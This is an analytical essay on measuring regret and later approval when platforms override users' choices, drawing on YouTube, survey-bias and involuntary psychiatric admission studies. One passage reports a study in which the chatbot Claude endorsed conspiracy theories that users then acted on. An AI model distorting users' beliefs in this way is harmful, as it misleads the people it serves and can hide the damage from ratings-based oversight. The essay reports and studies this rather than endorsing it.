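Mozilla's headline finding was that YouTube had recommended 71% of the videos people reported. According to Tubefilter, the journalist Casey Newton objected that recommendations account for most of what people watch, so they should also account for most of their regrets. In 2018, YouTube's chief product officer said that recommendations drove at least 70% of watch time. We would therefore expect a figure of roughly 71% if recommended videos were no worse than others. The comparison is rough because share of watch time is not the same as share of videos watched, and Mozilla's volunteers may have used YouTube differently from most people.

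Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched, compared with 9.6 of every 10,000 they had searched for. Mozilla describes the first rate as 40% higher, though it is closer to 45%. The absolute difference is about four reports per 10,000 videos.

Other differences between searching and following recommendations could explain this gap. People often search because they want something in particular, and follow recommendations when they have spare time. Those following recommendations might regret the idle half hour rather than the video.

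Blame is another complication. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2024) cites a definition of regret as an emotion of self-blame. Someone who searched for a video may therefore regret it more than someone who accepted a suggestion. But she may also be less likely to report it, since Mozilla had set out to investigate YouTube's algorithm and she thinks the mistake was her own. If volunteers were 69% as likely to report a regretted video when they had searched for it as when YouTube had recommended it, searched-for and recommended videos would cause regret equally often. We can't determine from Mozilla's data whether reporting rates differed by that much.

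Volunteers reported 17.5 videos per 10,000 in countries where English isn't the main language, and 11.0 in countries where it is. Mozilla suspects that YouTube has a bigger problem in other languages, but accepts that cultural differences in reporting could partly explain the gap. If differences in reporting can contribute to a gap that large, they could also contribute to the smaller one between recommendations and searches.

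Mozilla also found that 43.3% of the regretted recommendations with a trail were unrelated to what the volunteer had watched before. We can't tell whether that is high, because Mozilla didn't work out how often recommendations that people did not regret were also unrelated.

### What the reported videos were like

Research assistants at the University of Exeter checked 1,141 of the reports against YouTube's Community Guidelines. From their judgements, Mozilla estimated that 12.2% of reported videos should not have been on YouTube or should not have been recommended. The other reports may still be valid, since a video can waste someone's evening without breaking any rule. But the estimate suggests that the alarming examples in Mozilla's report, such as false claims of election fraud, are not typical of what people regretted.

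The estimate also casts doubt on Mozilla's comparison of its regret rates with YouTube's published estimate that about 17 of every 10,000 views went to videos that broke its rules. Mozilla says that its rates, which are no higher, give some support to its concept of a regretted video. But if 12.2% of the reported recommendations were unfit, volunteers reported only about 1.7 unfit videos for every 10,000 recommended videos they watched (0.122 × 13.9). Unless they came across far fewer rule-breaking videos than the average viewer, they left most of those videos unreported. The two measures therefore mostly count different things, even though their totals are similar.

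Mozilla acknowledges that its volunteers may not resemble other YouTube users, and that many factors may affect which videos they report. Volunteers may also mean different things by "regret", which Mozilla deliberately left undefined. Mozilla also notes that the study is observational, so it can't explain why YouTube recommended a particular video to a particular person. Its summary adds that some regrets emerge only after weeks or months of recommendations, and that stories convey these better than data about single videos.

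Mozilla had also hoped to learn whether people report more or less often after their first report, but it couldn't tell from its data. A company that tracks regrets over time would need to know this, since the number of reports might fall only because people get tired of filling in forms. According to Tubefilter, YouTube replied to the study that its internal surveys show users are satisfied with its recommendations. Regular surveys of a sample of users at least reach people who would never file a report.

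### People cannot report what they never saw

A system that filters what people see can mistakenly show them something they will regret or hide something they would have valued. People can report only the first mistake. When a video never appears, they have no page on which to click Mozilla's icon, and they often don't know they missed anything. Counting regrets therefore favours systems that hide too much.

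Suppose a platform could offer a user 1,000 videos in a month, of which she would value 900 and regret 100. Each video she values is worth 1 point to her, and each one she regrets is worth −3 points.

| Filter | Valued videos shown | Regretted videos shown | Regrets per 1,000 shown | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| Moderate | 880 | 40 | 43 | 760 |
| Strict | 500 | 10 | 20 | 470 |

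The strict filter causes the fewest regrets, but it leaves her worse off than no filter. Dividing regrets by the number of videos shown doesn't help, because the strict filter also has the lowest rate. Randomisation doesn't help either. An experiment that randomly assigned users to the moderate or the strict filter would correctly show that the strict one causes fewer regrets, and a company that relied on that result alone would choose the worse filter.

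YouTube's rule about alerts has the same problem. A subscriber can complain about an alert that woke her, but she may never learn about a live broadcast she missed. The bias is only partial, because she might find the missed alert in the app's inbox or hear about the broadcast from a friend, and then regret missing it.

Timing may make the bias worse. Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec found that people regret actions more in the short term and failures to act more in the long term, according to a summary by Guo and colleagues. They studied people's own choices, so the finding may not apply to things a system withheld. If it does, a company that asks soon after an override will hear mostly about things that happened and too little about things people missed.

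One remedy is to show users a random sample of what the system withheld and ask whether they would have wanted it. People may judge a title in a list differently from an alert that arrives at the right moment, and a live broadcast will be over by the time they are asked. The resulting estimate of what users missed is imperfect, but it is better than none.

### Lowering regret without helping anyone

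To regret something, people have to compare it with what might have happened instead. An app can therefore reduce regret by hiding the alternatives. In the earlier example, an app sent a user to a restaurant instead of the better café she had picked. If the app also removed the café from its map and told her it had closed, she would be less likely to regret the restaurant, though she would be no better off.

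Hiding a café from a traveller wouldn't lower the regret in Uğurel and Yabe's travel simulation, because their formula counts the best outing available even if the traveller doesn't know about it. Researchers studying real people, though, have to rely on what those people know and are willing to say.

A system can also reduce regret by changing people's tastes. Suppose Bob, whom the system turned into a conspiracy theorist in an earlier example, reported regretting ten conspiracy videos in his first month and none in his sixth. The recommendations would seem to have improved, but the drop would be due to the change in Bob's tastes.

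Overriding a choice may even reduce regret, because the user no longer makes the decision. A subscriber who chose "All" and gets too many alerts can blame herself for the setting. One who misses an upload because YouTube withheld the alert may be angry with YouTube, but she has less reason to blame herself. If a company asks both whether they regret their decision, the second may report less regret even if she is just as unhappy. Asking whether they wish things had gone differently would be safer, because it covers both regret and resentment.

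### Asking about every session instead of waiting for complaints

Mozilla had to guess what it meant when its volunteers reported nothing. Researchers can avoid this by asking people to rate every experience in a sample, including the ones they were happy with.

In the Decision Regret Scale, an established instrument from medicine, patients rate five statements about a decision, including whether they would make the same choice again. Several statements give a steadier measure than a single question. But the scale suits one important decision better than dozens of trivial ones, and asking a user whether she would make the same choice again makes little sense if the system overrode it. A company could instead ask whether she would want the system to override her again in the same situation.

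Guo and colleagues considered the scale but chose a single statement, "I feel regret about this phone use session", which participants rated from 1 to 7. Seventeen Android users took part for a week in 2024. Software on each phone sampled periods of use. Whenever a participant opened an app during one of these periods, the software prompted them for their reason and then took a screenshot every five seconds. At 8 p.m. each day, participants reviewed that day's screenshots and rated each session. They recorded 3,946 sessions, or about 33 per person per day, so the full scale would have required more than 160 answers a day from each person.

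Participants regretted social media more than other uses of their phones, and they regretted sessions without a specific goal most of all. Guo and colleagues then used the AI model GPT-4o to classify 34,313 screenshots from social media apps by activity. People were most likely to regret viewing recommended content and comments. When participants opened a social media app to communicate with someone, they ended up doing something else there over 60% of the time, and they regretted those sessions slightly more.

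This result supports Mozilla's finding that people regret recommended content more. Differences in who files a report can't explain it, because participants also rated the sessions they didn't regret. But it doesn't show that recommendations cause the regret. People who open an app without a goal may see more recommendations and also feel worse about the time they spend, whatever the app shows them. The prompts may have added to the effect, since someone who has just reported opening an app to message a friend is more likely to remember that goal when she looks back at an hour of videos. The study was also small, and GPT-4o agreed with the human coders on 79% of the screenshots they checked.

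Cho, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Reflect, not Regret*, had already compared regret across the features of social media apps. According to Guo and colleagues' summary, people regretted passive uses such as viewing a feed more than active ones such as searching and messaging. Cho and colleagues attribute part of this to the apps' layout. Instagram, for example, places suggested posts next to its search function, which sidetracks people who came to search. Short recommended videos tempt people to watch "just a bit more", so they stay longer than they meant to.

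Such detail is useful to a company considering an override. If people regret the feed but not their messages, locking them out of the whole app also takes away the messages they value. Cho and colleagues' results suggest restricting only the feed. But they don't show that this would make users better off, because that depends on what people would do instead of using the feed.

Terzimehić and Aragon-Hahner (2022) used a questionnaire to ask which everyday activities people would have liked to do instead of the phone use they regretted. Their question makes people name the alternative, which a rating of regret alone does not. The answers may still be optimistic, because someone who says she would rather have gone for a run might have watched television if she had put her phone down.

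### Regret about relying on an AI

Regret can depend on who people think advised them, even when the advice is much the same. Narechania, Endert and Sinha (2025), in *Guidance Source Matters*, asked 87 people to choose which of a dataset's 33 columns would best explain a company's sales. Four of the five randomly assigned groups could ask for up to ten suggestions. The instructions told one group that these came from an AI model, another that they came from a human expert and a third that they came from a group of analysts, and gave the fourth no source. The fifth group got no suggestions. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had relied on the guidance and how much they regretted relying on it, both from 1 (none at all) to 7 (a lot).

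| Named source | Median number of suggestions requested | Median reliance | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Human expert | 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Group of analysts | 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| No source given | 5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The guidance differed slightly between groups. Every group had the same list of ten suggestions, seven relevant and three irrelevant, but the program delivered them one at a time in random order. Someone who asked for five would see 1.5 irrelevant suggestions on average, while someone who asked for three would see 0.9. People who thought the advice came from an AI typically asked for more suggestions, so they saw more bad ones as well as more good ones. They also relied on the suggestions a little more. This might explain some of their extra regret, but it can't easily explain all of it, because people who were given no source asked for just as many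 suggestions and had a median regret of 3.5.

Each group had only 17 or 18 people, so these medians are imprecise. Narechania and colleagues had not registered a hypothesis about regret in advance. In a regression that controlled for people's other ratings of the guidance, naming the AI raised regret by 1.46 points compared with naming the group of analysts (p = 0.02). In a second regression, which instead used the change in people's opinions between the start and end of the task, the difference was 1.06 points and not significant (p = 0.08). The result is suggestive and needs a larger study.

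People's regret also didn't match how useful they found the advice. Those who thought it came from an AI had the most regret about relying on it, but they rated its added value higher than those who thought it came from an expert or a group. Narechania and colleagues suggest that people may feel uneasy about having had help from a machine. If so, a company could make users regret an override less by attributing the override to "our experts" instead of "our AI", without changing what it does.

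Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for regret in what people wrote to the chatbot Claude. They used AI models to search 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025 for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. They call this disempowerment potential, because a transcript seldom shows whether the user ended up acting against their own values. Even the most common kind of severe case, in which Claude might distort someone's view of reality, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations.

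Sharma and colleagues also used the models to look for signs that the potential had become real, such as expressions of regret. They found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. In some of these, people had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude, then wrote that it didn't sound like them and that they should have trusted their own intuition. The researchers think the true figure is probably higher. They examined each conversation separately, so they would miss anyone who regretted a message but never returned to that conversation to say so. The models' judgements are also approximate. More than 95% of their severity ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels.

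Sharma and colleagues then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. But the share was well below average when there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted or made judgements against their own values.

The study compared different conversations and didn't follow the same users over time, so it doesn't show that people like such conversations at first and regret them later. People who tell Claude that it made them do something stupid are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up, so the low ratings add little to what their messages already show. The data also don't show how the same users would have rated a different answer.

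The conversations in which people took on false beliefs are more worrying. Some users came to believe conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships as a result. Most still believed them and expressed no regret, and in the rated sample, such conversations received more thumbs-ups than average. A company that counted either regrets or ratings would class these users as satisfied, because they judged the conversation using beliefs it had changed.

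In most of these cases Claude had done what people asked, so the regrets are about choices it honoured. A company might take them as a reason to override requests for ready-made messages, for instance by having the assistant ask what the user wants to say instead of writing the message. Regrets about drafted messages would then fall because fewer people would send them. But some of those messages would have gone well, and the people who never sent them would have no regret to report.

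## Asking people later whether they endorse an override

In a delayed endorsement survey, a company picks a sample of users from its record of overrides, lets some time pass and asks them whether they now approve. It doesn't have to wait for users to complain, and because it knows whom it asked, it can count those who approve, those who disapprove and those who never reply. It can also tell users about things they missed. But the approval rate can shift by tens of percentage points depending on whom the company asks, when it asks and how it words the question.

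### Decisions that move the answer

Suppose YouTube wants to know what subscribers think of losing their lock-screen alerts. It should sample from everyone whose alerts it withheld, and email the people it selects even if they have since stopped using the app. A question inside the app would be easier to run but would reach only people who still open it.

YouTube then has to decide how long to wait before asking. After a day, a subscriber has had some peace and quiet but probably hasn't missed anything yet. After six months, she may have missed a live broadcast she would have loved, but she may also have forgotten the channel. In *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender*, Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) describe creating POPROX, a research platform that emails personalised news to volunteers. They found little or no published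 research on how long a change to a recommender takes to affect users' experience, or how long the effect lasts after the change ends. YouTube can avoid relying on a single date by asking the same people several times.

Whoever runs the survey also has to decide whether to remind people what they originally chose. A subscriber who thinks the channel has stopped uploading may say she is happy with her notifications, but she can't endorse an override she doesn't know about. If YouTube reminds her that she asked for every alert, she can judge the override, but the reminder may also sway her. She might defend her old choice to seem consistent, or be angry to learn that YouTube ignored it. That anger matters, but it is weak evidence of whether getting fewer alerts was good for her. YouTube could first ask how satisfied she is, then tell her about the override and ask whether she approves.

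People also need to know which alternative they are comparing the override with. In interviews with psychiatric patients admitted against their will, those who approved said admission had got them treatment and prevented further harm. Those who disapproved thought less coercive help would have been enough. The approving patients seem to have compared admission with no help, and the others with less coercive help, so both could be right.

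An override should be compared with what the user chose. YouTube could show the subscriber the alerts it withheld, but her answer would depend on which ones it showed and in what order. If 3 of the 40 uploads she missed would have interested her, a list with those 3 at the top will make the override look worse than a list in date order.

The wording of the question can matter as much as any of this. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* reports on patients at two South African psychiatric hospitals. At discharge, two thirds recognised that they had needed to be in hospital, but only a little over a third said they were pleased about it. A company with similar results could truthfully report either figure as the share of users who endorse its overrides.

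For a welfare claim, the most relevant question is whether the user thinks she is better off than if the company had honoured her choice. Whether the company was right, whether she is grateful and whether she would want the same again are separate questions. Framing can also influence the answer, so the company should randomly assign users different versions of the question. If 70% say they are better off when asked one version and 45% when asked another, it should report both figures.

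### When a model answers for the users

Platforms already survey users, but mostly about broader matters than overrides. YouTube, for example, replied to Mozilla that its internal surveys show users are satisfied with its recommendations in general. A user can be satisfied with those and still resent being shown a video she had already rejected.

Stray and colleagues suggest showing people a monthly summary before a survey, which would give them more information to base their answers on. The platform could ask both how happy they are with the month and how well it matches their goals. Someone who meant to watch less but enjoyed every video might give a high score for happiness and a low one for goals. Stray and colleagues say some technology companies have already used versions of this idea, sometimes calling it "the regret test". To cover overrides, the summary would also have to list what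 the system withheld or replaced. Even then, one rating for a whole month can't show which of many overrides a user minded.

Few users answer surveys, so a platform may train a model to predict what the others would have said. According to Stray and colleagues, the platform usually collects labelled examples of something it cares about, from paid raters or from users' behaviour, including their survey responses. It then trains a model on these labels and applies the model to everything else. The platform can add the predictions to what the recommender optimises, or use them to decide which changes to launch or whether to move an item up or down the feed.

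A predicted answer is a proxy for a real answer, which is itself a proxy for welfare. The model's training data come only from people who responded, so its predictions reproduce any bias in who responds. Using the model to choose overrides adds another error. Suppose users would endorse every type of override 60% of the time, but the model predicts 70% for half of the types and 50% for the rest. A company that keeps the types with the highest predictions will expect 70% approval and get 60%. To detect this error, it has to survey people about the overrides it kept.

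The gap can go unnoticed if nobody checks the outcome. In 2017 and 2018 Facebook changed several of its recommendation systems to favour "meaningful social interactions", which Stray and colleagues describe as an explicit proxy for well-being. When they wrote in 2021, there was no public information about whether people's well-being had changed.

### People who leave before the survey

Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, a study by researchers at Apple, show why a survey of active users makes a product look better than it is. Let s be the share of users who are satisfied. A satisfied user is still active when the survey goes out with probability p, and a dissatisfied one with the lower probability p − Δp. In a simple version that ignores people who come back after a break, the share of satisfied users in the survey is:

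sp / (sp + (1 − s)(p − Δp))

Suppose that 60% of users are satisfied, p is 0.80 and Δp is 0.20. Of every 100 users, 48 are satisfied and still active (60 × 0.80), and 24 are dissatisfied and still active (40 × 0.60). A survey of the active users would then find that 67% are satisfied (48/72).

Xiu and colleagues' own formula includes people who were away in the earlier period and have since returned. They assume that 60% of these people are satisfied too, which reduces the bias, so the survey would show about 65% satisfaction. The 60% figure may be too high, because some of these people probably stayed away out of dissatisfaction.

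Xiu and colleagues studied how much a bad experience discourages people, using one exchange with a voice assistant from each of about 14,000 American smartphone users. Human reviewers judged whether each reply had been helpful. After adjusting for the device, the request and past activity, the researchers estimated that an unhelpful reply lowered the probability of returning by at most 3.2 percentage points. The effect peaked after about a day and was no longer significant after a week. With a Δp of 0.032, the survey would show 61% instead of the true 60%. But one bad answer is a minor annoyance, and a user whose chosen setting has had no effect for months may be much more likely to leave.

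Users who stay may also lower their expectations. New users of the assistant at first worded their requests in more varied and complex ways than existing users, but the difference faded over six months. Some had given up on the assistant, while others had apparently learned to ask only for what it could do. Users who have given up on a setting that does nothing may likewise seem content in a survey.

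A randomised control group doesn't remove the bias if the override affects who leaves. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied whether or not the company overrides them, and 80% of satisfied users stay in either case. Among dissatisfied users, 60% stay if overridden and 70% stay if their choice was honoured. A survey of those who remain will show 67% satisfaction among the overridden and 63% among the others, so the override will seem to have helped when it only drove away more of the dissatisfied users.

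The same arithmetic applies to people who stay but ignore the survey. The error depends on the ratio between the two groups' response rates. If 4% of satisfied users answer and 3% of dissatisfied ones do, the ratio is the same as in the first example (80 to 60), so a true 60% will again look like 67%, even though the response rates are only one point apart.

Low response rates are normal on platforms. POPROX's weekly survey is short, with one question for each thing it measures, but Higley and colleagues still report "very low engagement" and are considering whether to offer incentives. Their subscribers had agreed to take part in research, so a company surveying ordinary users shouldn't expect to do much better.

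Xiu and colleagues recommend sampling from a complete list of users instead of only the currently active ones. A company can also calculate how much missing answers could change the result. If 72 of 100 overridden users answer and 48 of them approve, the approval rate among all 100 must be between 48% and 76%. But if only 4 answer and 3 approve, the rate could be anywhere from 3% to 99%, and the company has to assume that the 96 who didn't answer resemble the 4 who did.

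### Involuntary psychiatric admission

In many countries, hospitals can legally admit people with a severe mental illness against their will. This is a much more serious override, and psychiatrists have long asked patients what they think of it. One justification is that patients refuse because they are ill and will be thankful later. The psychiatrist Alan Stone called this the "thank you" theory.

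In *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999), Gardner and colleagues interviewed 433 patients in Pennsylvania and Virginia within two days of admission, and reached 270 of them again a few weeks after discharge. Of 64 patients who had said at admission that they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) later said they had needed it. Of 198 who had said they needed it, only 9 (5%) changed their minds.

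Some of these people may just have answered inconsistently, but inconsistency alone should produce about equal numbers of switches in each direction. It might therefore account for about 9 of the 33 changes towards approval, which leaves 24 to explain.

But the 52% is a poor measure of how people judge being overridden, because many of those who said they didn't need to be in hospital had gone in voluntarily. Among committed patients who initially saw no need for admission, 61% still saw none afterwards, so only 39% had changed their minds.

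Accepting that they had needed help did not make people grateful, and they can still resent how they got it. At the second interview, patients reported about as much coercion as at the first, and their feelings about the admission had not improved. Gardner and colleagues therefore think "thank you" is a misleading name for the theory.

Later studies in Europe were larger. Researchers asked involuntary patients in 11 countries how right or wrong they now found their admission, from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right), and counted scores above 5 as approval. They used the same question in England and followed patients there for a year.

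| Patients | Time since admission | Number who answered | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 European countries | 1 month | 1,732 | 55% |
| 11 European countries | 3 months | 1,497 | 63% |
| 20 English hospitals | 1 month | 371 | 45% |
| 20 English hospitals | 3 months | 307 | 50% |
| The same 20 English hospitals and 2 more | 1 year | 396 | 40% |

If the English researchers had stopped at three months, they would have seen only rising approval. The lower figure after a year might mean that people changed their minds again or that different people answered.

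The approval rate also depends on the cut-off. At three months, 37% of the European patients did not count as approving, but this includes 11% who chose exactly 5. Only about a quarter thought their admission was more wrong than right.

Approval at three months ranged from 46% at the Swedish site to 86% at the Italian one. Differences in patients' sex, diagnosis and other recorded traits did not explain the variation between countries. The researchers wondered whether stronger legal safeguards led to more approval. Germany met all seven of their criteria for protecting patients and had high approval, while England met one and had low approval. But Sweden met five and Italy met three, so the law can't be the whole explanation. Hospitals may treat patients differently, or people in some countries may give higher ratings. A company that finds its overrides more popular in one country than another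 should consider the same possibilities.

All these studies lost many patients. Of 4,651 eligible patients in the 11 countries, half gave a first interview and about a third answered the question at three months. If everyone missing disapproved, the true approval rate would be 20%, and if everyone missing approved, it would be 88%. Neither extreme is plausible, but if patients who approved were twice as likely as the others to be in the final sample, the true rate would be 46% instead of the observed 63%. In England, researchers interviewed 778 of 1,570 eligible patients at the start and only 396 after a year. They suspected that approval would have been even lower than the 40% they found if they had reached everyone.

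### Whether the approval means what it seems to

Patients may have a reason to say they approve of an override even if they don't. An essay in Cato Unbound's *The Legal and Moral Problems of Involuntary Commitment* (2012) argues that former patients may agree that they needed treatment because agreeing shows they have recovered and helps them stay free. Gardner and colleagues think the patients in their study were unlikely to have done this, since they had left hospital and spoke confidentially to researchers. The patients also kept complaining of coercion, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had been afraid to criticise.

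The worry is more serious when people are still in hospital. Half of the European patients were still in hospital after one month, and about 14% after three. If pressure were the main reason for approval, we would expect more approval at one month than at three, but there was less. Some patients may still have felt pressure to approve, since recovery could have raised approval by more than leaving hospital lowered it. Companies can create similar pressure without meaning to. A user who hopes to regain access to a restricted feature might tell the company that the restriction was fair.

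A harder objection to answer is that some patients might have recovered without being admitted, yet still credit the hospital, because an acute episode of mental illness can ease with time. Kallert, Katsakou and colleagues (2011), in *Coerced Hospital Admission and Symptom Change*, found a significant but limited average improvement in symptoms. Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues (2011), in *Predictors of clinical and social outcomes following involuntary hospital admission*, also found only limited health and social gains over a year in England. These averages don't show how much of the improvement came from being admitted. They also don't show that admission failed, because it may have kept some patients from getting worse or coming to harm.

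Gardner and colleagues considered whether a better mood alone explained why patients said they had needed hospital. A better mood should have made all their answers more favourable, but their views on coercion and fairness barely changed. This is good evidence against a general effect of mood. Patients could still have inferred from their recovery that the hospital must have helped, while remembering how roughly people had treated them.

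Defenders of involuntary admission can also explain away disapproval. In the European study, patients with schizophrenia approved less often, and the researchers suggested that these patients may have had less insight into their illness. That may be true of some patients, but dismissing all disapproval this way would make the survey useless as a test. The same would happen if a company attributed every complaint about an override to the user's impulses.

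Nyttingnes, Husum and colleagues (2026), in *Patient experiences of coercion in mental healthcare*, looked for signs of later approval in 291 studies based on interviews and similar methods. Of these, 279 reported at least one negative experience of coercion and 167 at least one positive one. Studies of involuntary admission had similar findings whether researchers spoke to patients during the admission or afterwards, so Nyttingnes and colleagues found little support for the "thank you" theory that patients later come to approve. But they counted a study as reporting positive experiences if even one patient had one, so the count could stay the same even if the share of patients who approved doubled. They warn against reading the counts as a measure of how many patients hold each view.

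### Approval without a comparison group

A single approval rate is hard to interpret because nobody knows what people would have said if their choice had been honoured. *Coercion in psychiatric care* reports a Swedish comparison in which 51% of committed patients said at follow-up that they had been violated as a person during their care, as did 38% of voluntary patients. Much of the resentment may have been about psychiatric hospitals in general rather than commitment itself, although the two groups probably also differed in other ways.

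An approval rate of 63% among overridden users could likewise count for or against an override, depending on how users who weren't overridden feel. In an invented example, a company overrides some users at random and honours the choices of the rest, and 63% of the overridden users later approve. Overriding looks like a mistake if 80% of the others are glad the company honoured their choice, but much better if only 30% are glad and most wish it had stepped in.

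Even this comparison has a weakness, because each group judges a different decision, and people often come to approve of whatever they were given. It would help to ask both groups the same question, such as how well the past three months went or whether they would want the company to override such a choice in future.

A survey without a comparison group can still show which overrides people resent most. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports that 57.7% of European patients who had received forced medication approved of their admission three months later, compared with 64.6% of those who hadn't. Doctors didn't choose at random whom to medicate by force, so the medication may not have caused the difference. But the difference gives hospitals a reason to examine forced medication more closely, and a company could similarly use its surveys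 to choose which overrides to test in an experiment.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom Gardner and colleagues quote, argues that later approval can show it was reasonable not to give too much weight to the original refusal. Approval doesn't cancel the refusal, and he leaves open how many people have to approve. That number should depend on how much each side gained or lost. If 63 people each gain 1 point from an override and 37 each lose 3, the override does more harm than good, even though most people approve.

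A high approval rate is also a poor reason to override more people. In England, patients who had been functioning better at admission were less likely to approve afterwards. If hospitals started admitting people who were less ill, those patients might approve less often than the ones surveyed. Similarly, subscribers who have ignored a channel for a month may be content to lose its alerts, but YouTube couldn't infer from that how people who had ignored it for only a week would feel.

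## How far people come to approve of what was imposed on them

Many psychiatric patients later approve of a hospital admission they had refused, but a follow-up survey can't show whether the admission caused the approval. Experiments can test this better, because researchers can impose something on people at random and see whether they come to like it. If they do, part of the gain a company measures after overriding users' choices may reflect a change in the standard users judge by.

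### Liking what cannot be exchanged

In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught Harvard students to take and print photographs. Each student made two prints, kept one and gave up the other. A randomly chosen group could swap the prints during the next few days, while the rest knew their choice was final. About three days later, students whose choice was final had grown fonder of the print they kept, relative to the one they gave up, than students who could still swap. The effect was large (r = 0.45, or about one standard deviation), but it comes from only 24 people. The true correlation could plausibly lie between 0.06 and 0.72. The gap remained after the chance to swap had expired, though by then it was only marginally significant (p = 0.06).

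In Gilbert and Ebert's first experiment, students who knew they couldn't swap might have chosen more carefully. In their second experiment, which used art posters, the experimenter therefore mentioned whether the choice was final only after people had made it. Fifteen minutes later, the 14 people with a final choice ranked their poster higher than before (p = 0.04), but the 15 who could exchange theirs did not.

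Gilbert and Ebert asked other students to predict their feelings, and these students expected finality to make no difference. When another 89 students read a description of the poster experiment, 66.3% said they would rather be in the version that allowed exchanges. The photography students didn't seem to notice the effect either. Asked on a nine-point scale whether they wished they were in the other group, the two groups averaged 4.75 and 4.58.

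People may therefore object to being unable to reverse a decision and still end up more satisfied that way. But unlike overridden users, these students kept what they had chosen and lost only the option to change it.

### Defending a choice they never made

Cushman's *Rationalization is rational* describes rationalisation as acting, then concocting the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, and often adopting them. Experiments on choice blindness show people doing this for actions they didn't take. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most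 26% of the switches. When they missed a switch, they readily explained the choice, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the rejected face had.

People can give a glib explanation without their taste having changed. But in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), the same group later showed people the pairs of faces a second time and found that they had become more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) secretly reversed some of people's answers to a political survey. Participants corrected only about half of the reversals. When asked again a week later, their attitudes had moved towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had also been asked to argue for them.

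Suppose an app changes a subscriber's setting from "All" to a quieter option without her noticing, and the company later asks her why she likes fewer alerts. She may give good reasons, believe them and prefer fewer alerts from then on. If so, asking the question helped create the approval that the company recorded. The effect is probably weaker for people with firm preferences, since they are more likely to notice the change. For the same reason, a study that excludes everyone who noticed will overstate how easily people's preferences change.

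### When selection looks like a change of mind

Psychologists had long believed that ordinary choices change preferences too. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let each choose one of two as a gift, and then asked for new ratings. The women rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. Many researchers later used this free-choice design and treated the widening gap in ratings as evidence that people justify their choices to themselves.

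Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the gap between people's ratings of the chosen and rejected items would widen after the choice even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are noisy, and the choice reveals something that the first rating missed. Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 for a toaster and 5 for a kettle, but she happens to rate both 5.5 the first time. The researcher offers her the pair because she rated them equally. She will usually take the toaster, and her second ratings will on average be 6 and 5. The gap has grown from 0 to 1, although her liking for each appliance never changed.

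Chen and Risen tested the standard design for measuring how choosing changes attitudes by having some people rate every item twice before choosing. Between the two ratings, the items people later chose still rose relative to the ones they rejected, though the choice came too late to have caused this. Researchers using the standard design had been counting this selection effect as a change of attitude.

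Improved designs subtract the spread that appears when the choice comes last, or use choices that can't reflect existing tastes. *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies with such designs and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. The criticism of the method was therefore right, but a moderate effect remains after correcting for it. The criticism also doesn't undermine Gilbert and Ebert's poster experiment, because they randomised whether the choice was final after people had already chosen, so selection would affect both groups equally.

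A company can make the same mistake with overrides. If it lets people undo an override and surveys those who kept it, those people will like the result better than the company would have predicted from their original settings. This is because some of them had wanted the change all along, as their choice to keep it showed.

People seem to come to like an option more when they think they chose it. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan, 2010), people chose between holiday destinations they couldn't see, so existing tastes couldn't guide them. They later gave higher ratings to the places they believed they had picked, but their ratings didn't change when a computer openly did the picking. If this carries over to apps, a disclosed override should produce less such rationalisation than a hidden one.

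The evidence is weaker for another standard experiment on self-justification, induced compliance, in which people write an essay against their own views. Their attitudes are supposed to shift towards the essay's position if they feel that they wrote it freely. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers et al. (2024) discuss their failure to reproduce this effect and find that small samples and closed data are common in the literature. This doesn't refute the results on finality or free choice, which come from other designs, but Gilbert and Ebert's experiments were also small and date from the same period, so they deserve some of the same caution.

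### Approval before the effects arrive

People who approve of a change after living with it may have learned that it is good. A subscriber can learn much more about a quiet phone in three months than a student can learn about a poster in fifteen minutes. Researchers can rule out this kind of learning by measuring attitudes before the change has had any effects.

In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) told 76 students that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. One randomly assigned group also read that the government would definitely introduce the lower limits. Another read that the government would introduce them if a majority of officials voted in favour, which would probably happen. Compared with a group who read only the experts' view, students who were told the limits were definite liked them more, and students who were told they were probable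 liked them less. Both effects appeared among students who drove often (standardised coefficients of 0.41 and −0.40) but not among those who seldom drove.

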